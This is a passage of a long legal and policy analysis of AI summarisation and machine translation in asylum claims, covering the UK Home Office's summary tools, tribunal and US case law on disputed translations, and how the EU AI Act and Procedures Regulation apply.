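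A better test would follow the same interviews through each step. Bilingual listeners would compare the recording with the transcript, and other readers would compare the transcript with the summary. The Home Office would then know how many errors came from interpreters and how many from the software. Interpreters would probably cause many of them, since UNHCR found interpreting problems in half of the interviews it observed. The Home Office only partly accepted UNHCR's audit recommendations on interpreter training, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

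### The Home Office's case

The department mainly argues that the tool saves time without deciding anything. In the pilot, caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average. APS saved 37 minutes a case. In the evaluation's sample of finished decisions, a similar proportion passed the quality check with and without the summary tool, and none of the reasons given for failing a decision involved the tool. None of the eleven caseworkers interviewed after the second trial thought that a summary had influenced a decision.

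A summary could be especially helpful to a department that keeps losing staff. Tuckett reports that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, and that people typically left the job after about 11 months. A caseworker who takes over a colleague's interview may understand the transcript better after reading a one-page summary.

Human readers also make mistakes. Tuckett calculated that only 54 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard, as did 64 per cent of interviews. The Home Office's figure for decisions was 62 per cent. The interviews took place before ACS went into general use. A fair trial would compare the tool's summaries with caseworkers' notes on the same transcripts and count the material facts that each left out. The evaluation contains no such comparison.

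The reported time saving is harder to reconcile with the claim that caseworkers read everything. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. The published percentages imply about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. For a 15,000-word transcript, that means reading about 210 words a minute without the summary and 310 with it. The faster speed is possible, particularly for someone who already knows the outline, but it is quick for a document in which one pronoun may matter. Some of the saving may also come from caseworkers not having to reread interviews they had already read or conducted. The caseworkers reported their own times, and the evaluation doesn't show how closely they read.

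Decision-makers' working conditions make shortcuts and automation bias more likely. In a survey of 252 decision-makers for the same inspection, 84 per cent thought senior managers put quantity first, and only 2 per cent thought they put quality first.

Ministers respond that, in a routine quality check, assessors check whether the caseworker considered all the evidence. Norris cited this check in a letter in June, and Turley cited it again in August. The check does not cover the summary itself. An assessor may be able to tell from a decision letter that the caseworker overlooked a document, but not that the caseworker skimmed question 94 because the summary seemed to cover it.

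Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. According to its analysis, reported by Electronic Immigration Network, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. The minutes saved in the pilot have not produced an obvious improvement in either figure. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect both, so the figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down.

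### The legal opinion on correction, equality and disclosure

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson completed their opinion in February 2026, before the rollout, and Open Rights Group published it in March. It is advice to a campaigning client, based on public information, and no court has to follow it. It is less critical of the tool than the surrounding campaign is. If a caseworker uses the summary as an aid but properly considers the whole transcript, the barristers see no problem with how the caseworker weighed the evidence. They object that they found nothing to ensure caseworkers do this.

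The opinion argues that claimants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summary. It says the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling them. In a reply to an information request, which the opinion quotes, the Home Office said it does not tell claimants because the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript.

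That has some merit, since officials don't normally send claimants their rough notes. But a caseworker's notes record what he noticed himself, while an ACS summary may be his first contact with an interview somebody else conducted. The claimant is also the person most likely to notice a missing event. If somebody read him a one-page summary in Pashto, he could probably notice within a few minutes that it had merged the uncles.

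The argument about data correction rests on the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation that handles personal data must keep it accurate and explain what it is for, and people have rights to see their data and have mistakes corrected. The barristers conclude that the Home Office breaches these duties if its summaries are inaccurate, or if it doesn't tell claimants about the tool or let them see and correct the output. An exemption for immigration applies only where using the right would be likely to prejudice immigration control, and the barristers can't foresee how correcting a summary would do that.

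This argument helps the farmer because the summary itself counts as personal data. A lawyer who has corrected the transcript could also ask for the summary and insist that the Home Office correct it.

The public sector equality duty requires an authority to consider how its policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. Language is not a protected characteristic, but it is closely tied to nationality and ethnic origin, which count as race. If the tool summarised interpreted Tigrinya interviews worse than interviews in English, most of the errors would affect Eritreans. In the pilot, outcomes did not differ significantly for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test every group. The Home Office says its equality assessments demonstrate compliance, but the barristers could not confirm this because it had not published them.

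They also argue that the department had to investigate the tool's accuracy, its effect on decisions and the alternatives before adopting it. They suggest one alternative, software that labels passages in the transcript by topic, such as torture, without rewriting them. This would prevent a model from merging two uncles into one person, although the software could still miss a passage.

The Home Office has disclosed somewhat more since then, mostly under pressure. In April 2026 the junior minister Mike Tapp could not confirm whether it would publish its data protection assessments, and by October it had released only redacted versions. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook. Neither tool was on the public register of government algorithms by late October. The department told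 Illingworth's sources that records "are being completed retrospectively", although the courts and prosecution services had already registered their summarising tools.

### Whether OpenAI's policy forbids this use

OpenAI has since replaced the 2023 ban on high-risk migration and asylum decisions that it cited to Context. Its October 2025 usage policies set a narrower rule, which prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in migration and other sensitive areas without human review. A tool that summarises an interview for a human decision-maker appears to fall outside this rule, provided that the review is real. Even under the 2023 wording, it was arguable whether summarising evidence is part of making a decision.

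The Home Office also gets the model through Microsoft, so Microsoft's terms are probably the ones that bind it directly. Either way, a supplier's policy gives claimants little protection, because they are not parties to the contract.

### A possible inspection

In October 2026 the borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information about the Home Office's AI asylum tools while choosing its topics for the next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate would not confirm whether it was considering an inspection. The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

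An inspection could also cover software that the department never approved for this work. Tuckett found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, and 38 of the 252 decision-makers in the survey said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with the cases of misuse. Specialists can sample the summaries that ACS produces, but if a caseworker pastes an interview into a chatbot, there may be no copy of the output to check.

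## How courts and tribunals treat a disputed or AI-made translation

Claimants and their witnesses use chatbots too. On 5 October 2026 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears first appeals against Home Office refusals in the UK, decided an appeal in which a witness had used ChatGPT to translate his letter from Arabic.

### The letter in *AA*

In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes the relevant part of the judgment. The witness, YR, wrote in a letter that he and the appellant had taken part in political activities together in Egypt, and certified that the appellant was a "distinguished" member of the Muslim Brotherhood. When Judge CJ Williams asked how he had drafted the letter, YR answered that someone had helped him and that his daughter had then translated it into English.

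The judge then noticed that the translation ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format", add notarisation language or use "more neutral wording". Chatbots often end answers this way, and someone had evidently copied the offer along with the translation. When the judge asked about ChatGPT, YR said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to check that the meaning was the same. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had spotted this. YR had also not produced a proper witness statement with a statement of truth, the signed declaration that its contents are true.

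The Home Office's representative argued only that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement, not that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation. The case therefore does not settle how much weight an AI translation deserves, and First-tier decisions do not bind other judges.

The daughter's check was still better than any reported before the first refusals in the three American cases. If she reads both languages well, she could have caught a changed pronoun, a wrong date or a missing "not" before anyone relied on it. But the leftover sentence, which presumably had no counterpart in the Arabic, stayed in. She may have checked that every Arabic sentence appeared in the English without also checking that every English sentence came from the Arabic. That method finds omissions and mistranslations but can miss additions.

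A check that the meaning is "the same" can also miss differences in strength. If YR wrote *bāriz*, which can mean "prominent", "notable" or "distinguished", his daughter could reasonably have approved any of the three. The choice matters when the other side argues that a witness claims more than the appellant does. The tribunal's only evidence of the comparison was YR's own account, which he first gave when the judge questioned him about ChatGPT.

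The leftover sentence showed that YR had used a chatbot, but it was not evidence that the translation was wrong. If he had deleted it, the judge would probably have believed that his daughter had translated the letter, even though the translation would have been no more accurate.

### What Perez-Lastor had to prove

An applicant who says that a translation is wrong usually has to prove it. American courts worked out how to prove such errors in disputes about interpreters, and one of the most detailed decisions is the Ninth Circuit's *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000). Martin Perez-Lastor, a Guatemalan who spoke K'iche', had a K'iche' interpreter at his 1997 hearing. The immigration judge did not find him credible, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed. The Ninth Circuit voted two to one to order a new hearing. It held that due process requires competent translation, and that an incorrect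 or incomplete translation is equivalent to none.

The court accepts three kinds of evidence that a translation was incompetent, and Perez-Lastor had all of them:

- Wrongly translated words. The judge asked where in Guatemala he had lived, and the interpreter's English for his answer was "in the town that you just mentioned". The judge had not mentioned a town.
- Answers that do not fit the questions. Asked whether his family still lived in El Quiché province, he replied that his father had died. The court reasoned that he gained nothing by dodging such questions, so he had probably not understood them.
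- The speaker's own complaints. He said several times that he did not understand, starting at the beginning of the hearing.

He also had to show *prejudice*, meaning that "a better translation would have made a difference in the outcome". The court called this standard "onerous, but not insurmountable". It also quoted a less demanding version, which requires only that the problem potentially affected the outcome.

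How an applicant can prove prejudice depends on why he lost. If the Board believed him but found his claim too weak, he can show that he did not understand the questions or that the interpreter got his answers wrong. If the Board disbelieved him, he can show that the translation caused the disbelief. A few wrong words may be enough, as may a translation so vague throughout that he seemed evasive.

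One contradiction in Perez-Lastor's case may have been a misunderstanding. He had written that he belonged to a civil defence unit in his home town, but at the hearing he denied belonging to one "in Guatemala". Guatemalans often call their capital "Guatemala", so he may have been denying only that he had joined a unit there. The judge's questioning made such misunderstandings worse. When the judge asked whether Perez-Lastor's mother and sister could be safe in Guatemala City, he was told it was not safe for them. The judge kept demanding a yes or no, and finally asked the interpreter, who said, "Yes, they've been safe."

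Judge O'Scannlain wrote in dissent that Perez-Lastor had neither identified the mistranslated exchanges nor revealed what he would otherwise have said, and that any judge can imagine a winning case for an applicant. The majority replied that the court could not require him to produce his original K'iche' testimony because nobody had preserved it. The majority is right about the missing words, but the dissent also has a point, because Perez-Lastor knew what he had meant and could have said so in a sworn statement with a better interpreter.

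Later applicants had good reason to be specific about what was misunderstood. Mendoza had trouble with only "very few words" and identified no misunderstanding that could have affected the decision, so the Ninth Circuit (2004) presumed that there was none. In Aymo's case, the immigration judge had disbelieved him, and the Ninth Circuit (2018) relied on *Perez-Lastor* and ordered a new hearing because of incompetent translation. The Sixth Circuit had already found a due process violation in *Amadou v. INS*, where inaccurate interpreting led to an adverse credibility finding, as Norton Tooby's *Post-Conviction Relief for Immigrants* notes.

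### Applying the test to a statement translated by an app

When the disputed translation is a written statement, two of the three kinds of evidence are unavailable. A statement has no questions, so it cannot show mismatched answers. The applicant also has no reason to complain while the app is translating, because he cannot read its output. The only remaining evidence is direct proof of a wrong word, which requires the original.

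How much the original proves varies with the error. These are the three examples from earlier sections:

| Error in the English | Why the claim failed or might fail | What could prove the error |
|---|---|---|
| "We" for "I" | The judge disbelieved her because of it | The Pashto text, if it shows the ending or pronoun for "I" |
| "When" for "because" | The official may believe him but see no protected reason | The dictated recording, or his own testimony if nobody saved one |
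| "My boss" for *mi jefe* | Either reason | Her testimony and someone who knows the regional usage |

The pronoun case fits *Perez-Lastor* best, because the judge cited the discrepancy as a reason for disbelief and a Pashto reader can identify the word that caused it. The farmer's position is weaker if he dictated into an app and kept no record. The *mi jefe* case is the hardest of the three, because a court that required proof from the original text alone would never find the error.

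An applicant cannot normally present a new translation for the first time in federal court, because federal courts review the record that the immigration authorities compiled. She would have to ask the immigration judge or the Board to reopen the case, usually within 90 days of the final order, and show that the evidence was not available at the hearing. If she discovers the error in her English statement a year later, she has probably missed that deadline.

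The constitutional argument may also be weaker if the applicant's own app made the mistake. Perez-Lastor complained about interpreting at a government hearing. Here, the government can say that it gave the applicant a fair hearing on the papers she filed. She could still argue that the judge unreasonably ignored her explanation, provided she found the error in time to give one.

Perez-Lastor had signed a statement in English, a language he could not read. It described the deaths of many relatives and listed the places where he had lived. The judge asked whether he understood the statement and refused to admit it when he said no. An honest applicant with an app-translated statement might well give the same answer. The Board later treated Perez-Lastor's failure to testify about events described in the statement as a sign of dishonesty. The Ninth Circuit could not separately review the judge's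 refusal to admit the statement because Perez-Lastor had not raised the issue before the Board.

The remedy in his case is worth copying for documents. The Ninth Circuit said that no one should use the 1997 testimony as evidence at any future hearing on his eligibility. A tribunal that accepts a corrected translation could rule that no one may use the faulty version to test the applicant's credibility. If both versions stay in the file without explanation, a later official may compare them and find a new contradiction.

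### Google Translate in two American criminal cases

When the exact words are on record, machine translation errors can be easy to prove. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, on the interpreters' blog rpstranslations (2026), describes two American traffic stops in which police officers used Google Translate to ask for permission to search. In one, in Kansas, the software translated "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* can mean to look for something, and translating the Spanish back gave "Can I find the car?" Professional interpreters examined the exchange, and one testified that the translation did not adequately convey the question. In 2018, the court excluded the drugs the officer had found, which weighed about 14 pounds.

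In the Pennsylvania case, the driver and the officer passed a phone back and forth. Google Translate left some long Spanish answers untranslated and turned another into a remark about "a bear for the girl". The officer's car contained professionally translated Spanish consent forms, but he did not use them. A court excluded the evidence, and the state's Superior Court upheld that decision in 2021.

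An asylum applicant could use the same methods, but would probably need stronger proof. In those cases the prosecution had to show that the driver had freely agreed to the search, so serious doubt about the translation helped the driver. But an asylum applicant carries the burden of proof, so the same doubt may leave the official unpersuaded.

### Interpreters in British hearings

The Upper Tribunal's *TS (interpreters) Eritrea* (2019) sets out the British approach to disputed interpreting. At the start of a hearing, the judge should ask questions and consider the replies to check whether the interpreter and the appellant understand each other. The tribunal says an experienced judge can usually detect difficulties without speaking the language, for instance when a long answer gets a very short translation. The parties should raise any problem at once. A later appeal will probably fail if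 nothing suggests that the interpreting affected the outcome, for example when the adverse findings do not depend on oral evidence.

Preferring the documents to interpreted testimony makes sense if the documents are sound. But if an app has mistranslated the appellant's written statement, the court interpreter may be the first person to put her account into accurate English, and a judge who prefers the written statement would be relying on the worse translation.

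The facts of *TS* also show how hard it is to challenge an interpreter, even with expert help. The appellant, an Eritrean, testified in Amharic. Her solicitors paid for a second interpreter to sit at the back and check the official one, and he passed her barrister a note saying that she and the official interpreter were not understanding each other correctly. The judge refused to "act as the referee between two different interpreters" and wrote of "a whiff of tactics". He could not tell which of them was right, but a third interpreter could have settled the matter from a recording.

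The argument reached its peak while the appellant was answering a question about whether she had travelled from Switzerland to France alone or with others. The judge thought this detail only marginally relevant. In the Afghan woman's case, a discrepancy about the same kind of detail led to a refusal.

According to the barrister's statement, the official interpreter approached her at a bus stop after the hearing and said that the appellant had been lying and that Eritrea was safe. The statement apparently never reached the judge, who dismissed the appeal. Garden Court Chambers' *The Upper Tribunal gives guidance on the proper role of Tribunal interpreters* reports that the Upper Tribunal found an error of law and sent the case back for a fresh hearing.

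In one case, a lower tribunal provided a French interpreter for a man who spoke only a "little bit of French" and had asked for another language. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal judge said the man was plainly entitled to challenge adverse comments about the quality of his evidence. *UK’s court interpreters fear cost-cutting is threatening fair trials* (Staton, 2019) describes a judge who reprimanded a Dari speaker for evasive answers given through an interpreter. His lawyer was surprised, because the man had told the story many times before.

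Tests do not always screen out bad interpreters. In *A Translation Crisis at the Border*, an interpreter named Martín says he deliberately invented material in an exam for Lionbridge, which provides telephone interpreting, and still passed. Lionbridge declined to comment. UNHCR's audit of British interviews suggests that interpreting failures are not rare, although it counted minor problems as well as serious ones.

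It would therefore be unfair to reject software for falling short of a perfect interpreter. However, none of this evidence gives an error rate that can be compared with a machine's. An interpreter's mistakes at a hearing at least happen in front of other people, who can ask again. Everett (2023) argues that American due process should guarantee competent, clear and complete interpreting in asylum interviews as well as deportation hearings, with judicial review when a failure harms the applicant. The case for such review is at least as strong for a written translation, because the applicant had less chance to notice the error.

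### Translated documents in British appeals

An applicant who cannot afford a translator may have no safe choice. In one unrepresented man's case, the Upper Tribunal held that a judge has no obligation to consider untranslated documents. In *Another Barrier to Justice*, an article for the British charity Right to Remain, Ally tells applicants not to use tools like Google Translate, because they are often inaccurate and the Home Office will not accept the results. A tribunal may still hear a witness about a letter that ChatGPT translated, as in *AA*, at least when a person has checked the translation and the other side doesn't object.

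The tribunals' 2018 practice direction, quoted in an Upper Tribunal decision, described the best practice as a typed translation, signed and certified as accurate by the translator, next to a copy of the original. Placing the translation next to the original is the most useful part of this advice, because any bilingual reader of the file can then compare the two, whether a human or a machine made the translation. The First-tier Tribunal (2024) has since issued a new practice direction covering bundles and witness statements.

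Filing more translations does not necessarily help an applicant. In another case before the Upper Tribunal, the first judge had disbelieved the appellant's account of past persecution and had given no weight to three sets of translations because they varied significantly. Two good translators can choose different words, so a judge needs to know whether the differences concern style or facts. An applicant who runs a letter through three apps and files all the results could damage their case. They would do better to file one translation and have a bilingual person explain any disputed sentence.

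Correcting a translation can also cause problems. A Bangladeshi notary made mistakes in translating an arrest warrant and later wrote letters correcting them. The appellant's lawyers argued before the Upper Tribunal that the first judge had taken the wrong approach to those letters. A judge may reasonably wonder whether someone has altered a document to fit the case, but can find out by having the disputed words checked in the original warrant.

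Judges sometimes look at a translator's status instead. A barrister argued before the Upper Tribunal that a judge had been wrong to give documents no weight for lack of a "Home Office approved translator", and that the appellant's lawyer could have addressed any doubts about the translation at the hearing. This seems right, since the 2018 wording required a signature and a certificate of accuracy, not Home Office approval.

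### New rules on AI translation

Civil courts in England and Wales require a translator to certify the translation of a foreign-language witness statement, but this rule may be relaxed. In its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council asked whether to also permit publicly available machine translation. The party would have to name the tool, and the other side could check the translation with the same tool. The Council did not want to discourage people without lawyers, who may be unable to pay a translator. It considered limiting the permission to lawyers but thought this "unduly restrictive".

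These rules would not apply to asylum appeals. Running the same tool again would be a poor check there, though a tempting one, because the tool will often repeat its mistake, as it probably would with *mi jefe*. If the company has updated its model in the meantime, a different wording won't prove that the first one was wrong. The Council's observation that both the original and the translation should be available is more useful.

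After the consultation, the Council decided to keep exploring "proportionate transparency" about AI in trial witness statements, with a final report due later in 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026).

Confidentiality is a further obstacle for British immigration lawyers who want to check a translation with a chatbot. *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, concerned lawyers' misuse of AI. The Upper Tribunal observed that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT waives confidentiality and legal privilege, the protection for communications between lawyers and clients (Mondaq, *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*). A solicitor who pastes a client's Pashto statement into ChatGPT to look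 for translation errors may therefore expose the statement.

Canada has the clearest of these rules. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since 7 September, requires parties always to disclose the use of AI for translation or transcription. A human translator must sign a declaration with every translated document and state whether AI was used. Parties may not use AI to generate or materially change a refugee claimant's narrative or any other personal evidence, though they may use it to correct spelling and grammar.

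The line between translating and changing evidence will not always be clear. A chatbot may make a hesitant, repetitive account fluent while keeping every fact, and an official may then judge the applicant's credibility partly on that fluency. A human translator can restore the hesitation, but only by comparing the two versions closely. The rule also makes no provision for applicants who have an app but no translator, since disclosing the app does not replace the human translator's declaration.

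The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's internal policies also prohibit staff from using AI when preparing and deciding cases, according to its *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI in IRB proceedings* (2026). British caseworkers, by contrast, may start from an AI summary.

If YR had sent his letter to the Canadian board, he would have had to disclose his use of ChatGPT, and his daughter or another translator would have had to sign a statement vouching for the English translation. The judge would then have known before the hearing whom to ask about the word "distinguished".

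## What European Union law requires when AI translates an asylum claim

European Union law, unlike Canada's, has no specific rule on AI translation, so asylum seekers have to rely on two more general laws. The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which regulates AI across the whole economy, sets conditions for software that authorities use in sensitive work. The Asylum Procedures Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348*, 2024) governs how member states handle claims and has applied since 12 June 2026. It guarantees an interpreter and a recorded interview but, as Johari points out, does not require authorities to disclose their use of AI or verify its output.

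### How the AI Act classifies asylum tools

The Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, which authorities may still use. Annex III lists these systems by purpose. Point 7(c) covers systems that help asylum authorities examine whether applicants are eligible for protection, including whether their evidence is reliable.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a promise that an official will check a tool's output does not change its classification under this list. The US Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, relied on human review to keep some tools off its own list. Under the draft guidelines, point 7(c) also covers early steps in a case, such as analysing an interview or a document, if they matter to the decision.

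It covers a translation company that the authority hires, but not an applicant who uses an app on his own phone, or a volunteer who helps him. The case of a caseworker who pastes a letter into a general chatbot is less clear, because classification depends on the purpose the developer intended. Under Article 25, an authority that gives an existing tool a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties.

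A tool on the list can still escape the high-risk label. Article 6(3) lets its developer, whom the Act calls the *provider*, claim an exemption if the tool meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting papers into fixed folders.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the grammar of a decision.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
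- It performs a task that only prepares for the assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the tool in an EU database. For asylum tools, the entry goes into a section closed to the public, so an applicant's lawyer cannot look it up. National supervisors can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

### Translation as a "preparatory task"

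The preparatory condition matters most for translation. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of preparatory tools, including "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital does not define "initial", but it lists these systems beside tools for indexing and searching files, so the most natural reading is a rough translation that helps someone sort the papers at the start of a case.

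The European Commission's draft goes further. Its examples of exempt preparatory tools include systems that transcribe interviews, translate interview transcripts or produce neutral summaries for the file. An interview transcript is hardly an initial document, since it is often the most important evidence in the case. A summarising tool like the British Home Office's might also be exempt if its summaries were neutral.

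The Commission would withdraw the exemption from a tool that assesses credibility, links the applicant's statements to the law, or introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". A mistranslation can introduce such elements. When software changed "I" to "we" in the Afghan woman's statement, it added companions she had never mentioned.

A provider would answer that classification depends on a tool's purpose, and that adding companions is not the purpose of a translator. The Commission probably meant this, because its other examples describe functions rather than mistakes. But this reading makes accuracy almost irrelevant to the exemption, since a program that mistranslates every tenth Tigrinya sentence would qualify on the same terms as one that never makes a mistake.

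### Should the exemption cover an applicant's account?

There are good reasons to exempt some translation. A translator, human or machine, doesn't recommend refusing anyone, and the official still has to weigh the evidence. Applying the full high-risk duties to every tool that translates a bus ticket or a school certificate would be expensive. An authority might respond by leaving more papers untranslated, and staff might turn to free apps that nobody has tested. The Act also doesn't regulate human translators, although they make critical errors too.

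Recital 53 justifies the exemption for preparatory tools on the ground that they pose very little risk to the assessment that follows. The argument against applying it to the translation of an applicant's statement is that an official who cannot read Pashto has only the translation to assess. If the translation gives the wrong person or date, the software has introduced an error on which the decision may rest. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemptions narrowly, and explains that an exempt tool should have no effect on the substance of a decision.

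The draft is also stricter about software that analyses recorded speech to suggest where an applicant comes from, as Germany's DIAS does. It lists such software among its high-risk examples but would generally exempt translation programs, which can have more influence on a decision. DIAS gives an official one clue about origin, which other evidence may outweigh, whereas a translation program can supply the applicant's whole account.

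Two exempt tools can also create a false contradiction when used together. The Commission would exempt a program that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements, provided it doesn't judge their significance. Suppose an applicant says the same Pashto sentence at two interviews, and the translation tool produces "we fled at night" once and "I escaped after dark" the other time. The comparison program would highlight a contradiction that the translation tool created. The draft addresses this by treating connected tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. But if an authority buys them separately and a caseworker copies text from one to the other, it is less clear that anyone would assess them together.

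A better test is how an official uses the translation. A rough translation used to decide which folder a letter goes into is preparatory, but the same translation is no longer just preparatory once an official quotes it in a refusal. A provider that follows the draft guidelines would probably claim the exemption in both cases. The guidelines are not law, but supervisors will start from them, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. It reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so the examples may change.

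### What high-risk status would demand

If a translation tool counted as high-risk, Article 14 would require the provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. That would mean at least showing the original beside the translation and warning about languages in which the tool performs badly. Article 15 would require the instructions to state how accurate the tool is, though an official could learn little about its accuracy in Pashto from an average over many languages.

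Article 26 requires the asylum authority to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Act doesn't explicitly require them to read the source language. The experiments on reviewers suggest that a trained caseworker with a quality score is not competent enough, though an authority might argue otherwise. The authority could meet the duty more convincingly by letting the caseworker call a bilingual reader about disputed sentences.

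Article 14(5) of the Act requires two people to separately verify a result from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, but lets states drop this requirement. Johari argues that this exception weakens oversight in asylum cases. The requirement never covered translation, however, so the exception removes no protection from an applicant whose letter a machine translated.

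Article 26 also requires the authority to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The authority must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an asylum case and its appeal can last longer.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation after a decision that relies on a high-risk system's output and seriously affects them. The authority must describe the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A useful explanation would identify the machine-translated document and the sentence that counted against the applicant. But the right applies only after the decision, and it does not include having the translation corrected. An authority might also object that it relied on the original document and not on the software's output, though that distinction is meaningless if no official could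 read the original.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them. These are the new dates for a translation tool that an asylum authority uses, assuming it is high-risk at all:

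| When the tool first goes into service | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| On or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Before then, with a significant redesign later | From the redesign |
| Before then, with no significant redesign | By 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline for existing public tools predates the delay, but the delay lets more tools benefit from it. An authority that installs a translation tool in November 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply at once. Other copies of the same unchanged model get the same grace period, even if another authority starts using them later.

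The legislators' main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. That is a fair reason to postpone testing and certification, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written yet. But it doesn't justify postponing notice to applicants, because an authority needs no technical standard to tell a man that software translated his letter. The duty to give notice is in the same part of the Act and was postponed with the rest.

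It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Its right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it lies outside the postponed sections. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not apply until December 2027. The grace period for existing tools also refers to the whole Act, which includes Article 86. An applicant could argue today that the right exists, but the authority would have a strong counterargument.

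A weaker duty already applies to all AI tools, including exempt ones. Authorities must take measures to help their staff understand AI, with attention to the people on whom they use it. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so authorities no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

### What European asylum authorities are known to use

There is little public evidence that European authorities use machine translation on asylum claims themselves. The Belgian prototype described earlier translated only notices, and Germany's dialect and transliteration software does not translate applicants' accounts.

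A draft Italian decree described in DataGuidance's *Italy* comes closer. Authorities would video-record asylum interviews and use automatic voice recognition to produce an Italian transcript, which someone would then read to the applicant in a language he understands. This may not involve machine translation, because if an interpreter speaks Italian during the interview, the software may only transcribe the interpreter's words. It could still get a name wrong or omit a "not", but the applicant would have a chance to notice such errors when the transcript is read back.

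Asylum authorities are likely to use more AI tools. According to Johari, the European Commission announced a Forum on AI in Migration in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI in asylum procedures. Translation would be an obvious use, but the closed section of the database will make it hard for outsiders to find out which authorities adopt AI translation.

### Interpreters, recordings and transcripts

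The Procedures Regulation protects an applicant's spoken testimony more than the documents he submits. The state must provide and pay for an interpreter when he needs one to register and lodge his claim, and for his interview. In the United States, an applicant brings his own. With limited exceptions, an EU authority must also offer an interview before it decides a claim on the merits, so it could rarely reject a first claim on the merits from documents alone.

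The Regulation does not expressly forbid software from replacing the interpreter, but its wording implies a human interpreter. States must prefer trained interpreters, and an applicant can ask for one of a particular sex. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that a Belgian court rejected the use of a fast-track procedure for an applicant whose nephew had interpreted by telephone in place of an official interpreter. The ruling suggests that courts would be sceptical of an improvised substitute.

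Article 14 sets out how the authority must record the interview:

1. The authority makes an audio recording and keeps it in the file. The directive that this Regulation replaced left recording optional.
2. The authority also produces a written report or transcript.
3. The applicant learns its entire content, through an interpreter if necessary, and can point out "incorrect translations" and other mistakes before the decision.
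4. The authority asks him to confirm that the record is correct. If he refuses, his reasons go into the file.
5. If there is doubt about what he said, the recording prevails.

The last step helps most when an answer has been mistranslated, because it gives the applicant's own words priority over any translation. If a similar rule had applied to the border interview in *Singh v. Bondi*, a court could have checked the audio recording, if one existed.

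A large exception applies if national law allows the recording or its transcript as evidence on appeal. The authority then need not ask the applicant to comment on the written record or confirm it, so an error may not be corrected until after a refusal. The Regulation gives applicants and their lawyers the transcript before the decision, but expressly guarantees access to the recording only on appeal. A lawyer in Vienna who has only the German transcript cannot tell that the interpreter changed "I" to "we".

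### A letter with the wrong date

Suppose the Pashto-speaking farmer applies in Austria and hands in a threatening letter dated 20/5/1400. In the solar calendar that Afghans used at the time, the fifth month begins in late July, so the date is 11 August 2021, four days before the Taliban entered Kabul. The authority's software converts the year correctly but takes the 5 to mean May, so the German translation is dated 20 May 2021. At his interview the farmer says that the letter came a few days before Kabul fell. The translation makes him appear to be wrong by nearly three months about the date of the threat that made him flee.

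| Stage | What the Procedures Regulation gives him | What high-risk status would add |
|---|---|---|
| He hands in the letter | Copies of any original the authority keeps | Notice that the authority uses the tool |
| Software translates it | No specific check | A competent overseer, and logs |
| Interview | An interpreter and a recording | Nothing further for the letter |
| Transcript | A chance to correct the transcript | Nothing further for the letter |
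| Refusal | Written reasons and information on how to appeal | An explanation of the software's part, if he asks |

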